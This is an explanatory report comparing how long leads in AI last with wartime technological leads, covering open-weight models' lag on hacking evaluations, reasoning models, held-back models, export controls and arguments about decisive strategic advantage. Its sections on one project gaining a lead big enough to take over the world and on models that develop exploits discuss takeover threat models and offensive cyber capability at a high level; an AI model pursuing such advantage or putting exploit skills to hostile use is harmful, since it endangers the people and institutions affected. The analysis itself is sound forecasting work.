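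### The lag in hacking skills

The most detailed test of a single skill is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. It compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones in mid-2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

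The institute also ran the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because they are few and include no defenders who fight back.

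The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out in November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match these two models.

Later measurements put the lag at the upper end of that range. In October 2026 the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the combined-index score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged the earlier GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking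 than the strongest closed American models.

### Reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

All these figures compare scores, and a model can take first place by being slightly better at what its rivals already do. GPT-4's year-long lead was of this type, since other companies also had large language models. A company has a paradigm lead when its rivals have nothing of the same kind. The clearest recent example is the *reasoning model*, which works through a long series of steps before it answers. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up around the time these models appeared.

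OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that they improved with more of this training and more time to think. The announcement showed that the approach was feasible and strongly hinted at the method, but OpenAI did not publish the details of the training. It also hid the models' raw reasoning and showed users only a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

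Rivals had to find out what to reward. Two plausible guesses were that OpenAI graded each step of the reasoning and that its models searched through many possible lines of reasoning, as a chess program searches through moves. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried both without success. It succeeded with a simpler method, giving its existing language model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarding it mainly for correct answers. The model learned to reason at length without being shown how.

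DeepSeek released a public preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the training. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. On difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

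Other measurements suggest a wider gap between R1 and the full o1. Raschka puts it 130 days behind at release, exactly the time since 12 September, so on that index R1 had matched OpenAI's first reasoning models. Epoch AI gives an updated R1 from May 2025 a score of 142.2, about the same as the full o1.

| Clock | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full o1 to R1, on DeepSeek's own tests | 17 December 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 34 days |
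| First reasoning models to a rival's preview | 12 September 2024 | 20 November 2024 | 69 days |
| First reasoning models to R1 | 12 September 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Full o1 to an R1 with about the same index score | 17 December 2024 | 28 May 2025 | at most 162 days |
| First reasoning models to another company's first place on the index | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 days |

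The second row best fits the definition of a paradigm lead, which ends when any rival has a working system. By that definition, OpenAI's public lead lasted about ten weeks. The last row shows that OpenAI stayed ahead in quality for a little over four months after that.

R1 was also much cheaper to use. In January 2025 Epoch AI described it as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the open models of mid-2026, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a company can match a rival's test scores long before it can take the rival's customers. *Decisive Economic Advantage* similarly argues that catching up in capability does not necessarily close the gaps in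 deployment and computing infrastructure.

### Models held back from release

A release date is not an invention date. If a company uses a model internally before releasing it, its private lead over a rival differs from the public one:

private lead = public lead + time the leader held its model back − time the rival held its model back

OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. Its private lead was those seven months plus its public lead of 352 days, about 18 months in total, minus however long Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus before releasing it. If Anthropic had it for three months, OpenAI's private lead was about 15 months, almost a third longer than the public one.

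The private lead in reasoning models was probably longer too. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which had made progress on simple mathematics problems. In 2024 it linked the project to OpenAI's work on reasoning. The first report came ten months before the release of o1-preview, but rivals may have had their own experiments by then, so that time cannot simply be added to the lead.

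The clearest case from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced in April that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, selected partners were already using it to find and fix them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The public could not yet use it. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model came out. This suggests that early access gave the partners a real advantage, though the count alone is not enough to tell which flaws the model found.

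Based on an aggregate of about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI called Mythos Preview a major advance in developing *exploits*, the programs that attackers use to take advantage of a flaw. But the model could not count as a leader in Epoch AI's study of which models held first place, because the study's data lists an early version of it without a score. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks, and companies seldom let outsiders run that many on a private model. Anthropic may not have been alone for long, since GPT-5.5 made a similar jump the same month.

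Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, two weeks after the previous Gemini, as the top model on the new Artificial Analysis index, but Zvi complained in *AI #192* that the public could not use it. Rankings that include such models date the lead from the announcement, while rankings limited to public models, like Raschka's, date it from the release. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day. The newsletter was relaying other reports, and this evidence does not show how much better the model was than the ones on sale, or how long Anthropic had had it.

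Followers also hold models back, which makes them look further behind than they are. In August 2026, Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios. Some American companies were also delaying releases over security risks at the time, so the gap between public models could have been wider or narrower than the gap between private ones.

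Benchmarks can hide a lead even when every model is public. Epoch AI notes that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. A much better model can then score only slightly higher, and a rival that reaches the top of the same test can seem to have caught up even if it is still behind. Combining many benchmarks and adding harder ones reduces the problem, but each addition can slightly change older models' scores and therefore the dates on which one model appears to have passed another.

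## Whether the historical cases can predict AI leads

Several writers have used past technological leads to predict how long a lead in AI might last or what it might be worth. They disagree about the history as well as about AI.

### Arguments from past leads

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting AI, made the best-known argument that a short lead could be enough. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that one project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to take over the world if it chose to, even in a *soft takeoff*, where AI improves gradually and many projects share the progress.

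Kokotajlo started from a forecast that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He guessed that the German forces of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of three years to about four months. Kokotajlo thought such leads were normal among technology projects. He did not expect spying and leaks to speed up nearly as much as research, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to test a bomb. He put the chance that one project would get a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

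By January 2021 Kokotajlo had decided that the argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has that its rival lacks and the time the rival needs to catch up. If the leader has 1,000 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 1,000 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If AI then makes everyone's research ten times faster, the rival can find those ideas in about five weeks. A lead measured in time therefore shrinks as general progress speeds up, unless the leader makes most of that progress itself. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

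He still thought that a lead of a few months to three years would probably be enough, and that a company doing 30% of the important research might get a lasting lead. But when a reader said the main claim had survived, he answered that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The correction also applies to the cases from the 1940s, because a four-year lead represents much more progress in a fast field than in a slow one.

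*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong forum post whose only example was the bomb, estimated that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was decisive and a two-year lead probably would not have been. By its rough figures, atomic bombing in the Second World War, including the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, cost about as much per death as fire raids. By 1950, atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper.

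One reply argued that the United States could not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union. Its bombs were small by later standards, it had fewer than 100 of them as late as 1948, and its bombers were slow compared with the new jet fighters. The official stockpile count supports the point about numbers, but the point about fighters is weaker because the MiG-15 reached squadrons only as the monopoly was ending. Another reply held that the United States did have a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. We can't tell which reply is right, because the United States never tried to use its monopoly to dominate the Soviet Union.

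According to the first reply, the bomb is a poor analogy for AI because the United States needed years to get from the first bomb to a large stockpile, while anyone can copy finished software at once. An AI developer could use its lead from the first day, as far as it had the chips to run the software, so a few months as the only developer with a new kind of AI might be worth more than the first two years of the atomic monopoly.

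But it takes time to turn a technical lead into power. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence, say that armed forces need far longer to test and adopt a breakthrough than researchers need to make it. The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) likewise found that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would not automatically dominate its rival. The political scientist James Fearon, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a huge lead would not make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed rival. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees, arguing that a large enough lead could let one side disarm the other. If Fearon is right, a lead as long as those of the 1940s would again be too short, or of the wrong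 kind, to decide a conflict between great powers.

### A model in which leads grow

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by RAND, agrees that the great technological leads of the past eroded, such as Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. It asks what would have to be different for a lead in AI to grow instead.

His model compares a leading economy with a following one. Output per person in each is

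y = k^α [X(1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

where k is capital per person, X the quality of the technology, a the number of AI workers per human worker, η the productivity of an AI worker compared with a human one, and α the share of output that goes to capital. Suppose α is one third, and the leader has twice the follower's value of X and twice its value of (1 + ηa). With equal capital, the leader produces about two and a half times as much per person. If investors then move capital until it earns the same return in both economies, the gap rises to four times.

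That gap would stay at four unless it reinforced itself, which Sytsma says could happen in three ways: better AI could speed up AI research, widespread use could produce data that improves the AI, or higher income could let the leader buy computing equipment faster than the follower. He ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions, and between 40% and 60% of the runs ended with the leader's income 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing. AI that improved AI research played a part in 96% of those runs. The median time to reach the 100-fold gap was about ten years with that mechanism and 14½ years without it, and the fastest runs took three years.

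These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for his assumptions, so they are not odds. His model also assumes that AI can replace human workers at every task and that companies can deploy it reliably. The times are more informative. Even the fastest run takes longer than any single AI model has stayed ahead. But Sytsma's model is about economies, and American AI models as a group have been ahead of Chinese ones since 2023, by an average of seven months. A country can stay slightly ahead for years while its rival keeps matching its old models, and the feedback in Sytsma's model might have time to take effect over those years.

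### What nuclear analogies are good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz groups them under early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules, so the length of technological leads is not one of the main subjects. She found that writers use the comparison to describe rivalry precisely, to warn against policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals respectable, none of which requires AI to be much like nuclear weapons.

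Predicting how long an AI lead will last from the historical cases requires those cases to resemble AI, and the differences Hatz lists between AI and nuclear technology are large. AI has uses throughout the economy, it is software and therefore hard to detect, and private companies develop it, whereas governments took control of nuclear technology early. She also reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars she reviews, warn that nuclear history is a single case.

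Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the bomb as somewhat more than a single case, because five major powers tried to build one during the Second World War and their results can be compared. The comparison helps explain why some projects failed, but it is much less useful for judging how long a lead lasts, since only one of the five succeeded during the war. Ord compares the history to "another traveller’s journey in a nearby land" and warns against using it as a map.

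### Secrecy and publication

Nuclear scientists tried secrecy before there was a bomb. Ord describes how the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept it quiet. Only one other person is known to have thought of it in the next five years. The secret was safe only until news of fission came out in January 1939, when Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard asked Fermi and Joliot-Curie not to publish, but Joliot-Curie's group did so that spring, and after that nobody could have contained the idea.

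*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) explains this by arguing that any technical achievement goes from impossible to inevitable over time. A leader who succeeds as soon as the achievement becomes possible does so when it is hardest. Rivals who start later find it easier, even without spies. Radar, the magnetron, chaff and the jet engine fit this pattern, since people in several countries invented each of them within a few years of one another.

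AI companies reveal more about their technology than the wartime governments did. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning models, it showed that they were feasible and hinted at the method, and DeepSeek released a preview of its own within ten weeks. The Allies revealed much less about the proximity fuze.

A company can sell access to a model while withholding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point and keep their discoveries to themselves. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from the public in 2026, but by announcing it, the company showed rivals that such a model was possible. On the whole, publication and product releases make AI leads shorter than the wartime ones, though holding a model back lengthens the private lead.

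### Spies, staff and rivals' outputs

Soviet spies probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by about a year. According to Hatz, Ord concludes from this that even a laboratory guarded like Los Alamos would leak its key ideas at a similar rate, so the leading AI project would have rivals close behind it. Ord therefore rejects plans that put off work on AI safety until just before someone builds a powerful system.

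Stealing a model could save much more time than stealing a bomb design did. The Soviet Union still had to make plutonium after it received Fuchs's papers, but a thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product and could run it on any suitable computers. Hatz cites a study of computing power by Sastry and colleagues, who see no direct nuclear parallel to this risk. The thief would still lack the know-how to build the next model, as the Soviet engine makers lacked the British skill with alloys, so the leader might regain its lead with its next release. It is hard to say how often theft has shortened a lead in AI, because thieves and victims have little reason to disclose it.

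Know-how mostly moves with people. The Soviet Union had to deport German engineers to get their know-how, while AI researchers can take theirs to another company by changing jobs. This mobility most affects leads between companies in the same country, because immigration rules, language and security concerns make it harder for researchers to move between the United States and China.

Rivals can also learn from a product by using it. A company can put questions to a competitor's model and train its own model on the answers, which saves some of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The closest wartime parallel, though not an exact one, is chaff, because every raid that used it scattered samples over Germany. The forecast in Tom's Hardware that Chinese models could fall further behind implies that American chips and model outputs both now help Chinese companies keep up.

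AI leads shrink when staff move to rivals or rivals train models on the leader's outputs, and any theft would shorten them too. The size of the effect depends on whether progress comes mainly from ideas or from computing power. A rival with the right ideas but too few chips gains little from stealing another idea, just as the Soviet Union gained little from a bomb design while it had no plutonium.

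### Uranium, plant and chips

Making the fissile material took most of the effort in the Manhattan Project. Ord puts uranium enrichment alone at about 60% of the project's budget. The United States spent $15 million on the bomb in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three, when it built and ran the production plants.

Chips have a similar role in AI, since training and running the best models takes very large numbers of them. Several proposals for governing AI copy the way governments control uranium and plutonium. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are a good point of control because they are physical objects and few firms make them. They also note that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

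The American attempt to control uranium failed because ore turned out to be common. A country that wants its own chips has to manufacture them, in factories as demanding as those that make turbine blades for modern fighters, a technology China struggled with for decades. On this comparison, a chip shortage could hold a rival back much longer than the uranium shortage held back the Soviet Union.

Better methods can reduce how much of a scarce resource a rival needs. The wartime American, British and Soviet projects all tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and gave up. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the improved machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A country that had thought of those changes in 1943 could have made bombs with far less industrial plant. DeepSeek, working under American export controls, also got close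 to the American reasoning models by finding a simpler method.

Chips therefore lengthen the American lead over China. They have little effect on leads between American companies, which can buy from the same suppliers if they have the money. This may be one reason a model typically keeps first place for only about seven weeks while Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months.

### The Nene and chip exports

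In 1946 Britain decided to sell the Soviet Union its best jet engine but not the right to manufacture it. The United States has faced a similar choice with AI chips. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200.

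Both governments relied on staying ahead of the technology they sold. Rolls-Royce had a better engine on the way when it sold the Nene, and Nvidia already had faster chips than the H200. The Nene sale shows the risk, because Soviet copies were in squadrons within about two and a half years.

A Chinese company, however, gains mainly by running the chips it buys, whereas the Soviet Union gained mainly by building thousands of copies of the 55 Nene engines Britain sold it. The company can use the chips as soon as they arrive, but copying them would take factories that China does not yet have. A sale of chips therefore shortens a lead much sooner than the Nene sale did. But the benefit fades as the chips become outdated, and the seller can stop supplying more, while Britain could not take back what Soviet engineers had learned from the Nene.

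Refusing the Soviets manufacturing rights for the Nene seems to have made their engines worse without delaying them much. Export controls on chips may be having a somewhat similar effect. They did not stop DeepSeek from releasing R1 in January 2025, but Sytsma thinks the gap in how much AI a country can run may matter more in the end. The controls probably lengthen the American lead by some months, and by more if the lead is measured by how widely each country can use its models.

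### AI that does AI research

The wartime devices did little to help invent their successors, but AI may be able to design better AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* claims that a small lead could grow quickly once one group automates AI research.

Suppose a leader is four months ahead when it automates its research and begins to work four times as fast. Its rival follows the same path and reaches that point four months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old pace. The rival now also works four times as fast, so it covers that progress in four months. It is still four months behind, but the gap between what the two can do is four times as large.

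The result depends on the leader keeping the faster method to itself. If it sold its research assistant to everyone on the day it was finished, both sides would speed up together, and the rival would make up the original four months of progress in one month. This is the mistake Kokotajlo found in his own argument. If instead the rival could not get enough chips to automate its research, or could automate only part of it, it would fall further behind every month.

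Automated research therefore would not by itself lengthen a lead in time, but it would make each month of the lead matter more, and it could make a difference in chips much more serious. A reader of Kokotajlo's review added that theft and leaks depend partly on how people behave, so they might not speed up as much as research. A leader could then get further ahead between leaks. The nearest historical parallel is the American lead in number of bombs, which was still growing years after the monopoly ended.

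### A worked estimate

The table gives the durations for the four technologies, measured in three ways. The first two measures start when the rival had public proof or a sample. For the bomb, that is Hiroshima, although Soviet spies had reported on the bomb earlier. The bomb counts as in service from 1951, when the Soviet Union had about 25. The nine-month figure is for the copy of the smaller Derwent engine.

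| Technology | Proof or sample to rival's first working version | Proof or sample to rival's version in service | Leader's first working version to rival's in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | about 6 years | about 6 years |
| Cavity magnetron | 6 weeks | 17 months | 4 years, 4 months |
| Chaff | none, as Germany had its own | 11 weeks | about 1 year, 8 months |
| Nene jet engine | 9 months | at most 2 years, 7 months | at most 5 years |
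| Median | about 5 months | about 2 years | about 4 years, 8 months |

The same four cases give a typical lead of five months or nearly five years, depending only on how the lead is timed. The choice of cases matters almost as much. In the middle column, leaving out the bomb lowers the median from two years to 17 months. Adding the Soviet copy of the B-29 bomber, which took about five years, and China's counterpart to the F-22 fighter, which took at least 12, raises it to nearly four years. A writer could therefore use accurate dates to argue either that leads are short or that they are long.

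The measured leads in AI are shorter than most of the historical ones. The fairest comparison is with the middle column, which measures the time from the leader's disclosure to a rival's usable version. OpenAI's public lead in reasoning models lasted about ten weeks, a tenth of the two-year median. The average Chinese lag of seven months is a little under a third of that median. Only chaff, which needed almost no factories, had a lag as short as the one for reasoning models.

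Kokotajlo's correction shows that calendar time is a poor way to apply a lead from the 1940s to AI. It is better to compare the rival's time with the leader's own. The United States took about three and a half years to build the bomb once it began in earnest, and the Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima. Britain took 16 months to go from the design of the cavity magnetron to a radar set at sea, and Germany took 17 months to go from a captured magnetron to its first few dozen sets. In both cases, a rival with proof that the technology worked and some stolen or captured help needed about as long as the leader had. The Nene jet engine does not fit this pattern, because Rolls-Royce designed and built it in five months, although the company drew on years of earlier work with Whittle's engines.

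By that rule, a rival should have needed at least ten months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning models, because reports of the project behind them first appeared ten months before their release. DeepSeek released a preview of its own model after ten weeks and the finished R1 after a little over four months. The preview therefore took at most a quarter of OpenAI's time, and R1 took less than half. DeepSeek probably had a good start, because it already had a strong language model, a stock of chips and published research to build on.

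Suppose a developer takes a year to get the next new kind of AI from the first promising experiment to release. A rival would have its own version three to five months after the release at DeepSeek's rate, or a year after it at the wartime rate. If the developer held the finished system back for three months and its rival did not wait, the private lead would be between six and 15 months. These ranges come from two wartime cases and one AI case, so they give only a rough idea of a lead's size. The lower end is more likely if several companies are already trying similar methods, as has usually been the case in AI. The upper end is more likely if the method needs far more chips than rivals can get, or if the leader keeps its method secret.

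Any such estimate also assumes that there will be a moment like the Trinity test when the new kind of AI starts to work. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that countries should be seen as running a marathon to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to one such finish line. If that is right, the date of the first working system may matter as little as the date of the first jet flight, since Germany's lead was gone by the time jet fighters saw combat.

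### Famous leads and typical leads

All of these cases are famous, partly because of how long the leads lasted or how much they mattered. Forecasters looking for a precedent for AI naturally think first of the atomic bomb, which had the longest lead of the four by every measure of duration in the table.

Other leads are missing from the comparison. Measured by first working device, the Soviet Union led Britain by about three years in the cavity magnetron, but hardly anyone counts that lead because the Soviet government did nothing with it. Very short leads are also easy to miss, since few people write histories of inventions that rivals matched within a month. The longest monopolies can be missing too, because a lead's length can't be measured until it ends. Germany never fielded a copy of the proximity fuze, so the fuze cannot go in the table.

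These omissions have different effects, so it is not obvious whether the famous cases make leads look too long or too short. AI gives one indication, because Epoch AI's list covers every model that took first place on its index, not just the memorable ones. GPT-4, the famous case, led for 352 days, while the typical model on the list led for about seven weeks, a seventh as long. If the bomb's four-year lead was as exceptional among the weapons of its time, the typical lead would have been about seven months, but there is no evidence that the ratio was the same in the 1940s. To find out, a historian would have to start from a list compiled for another purpose, such as every device the Tizard mission took to America, and measure how long the lead in each one lasted, including the forgotten ones.
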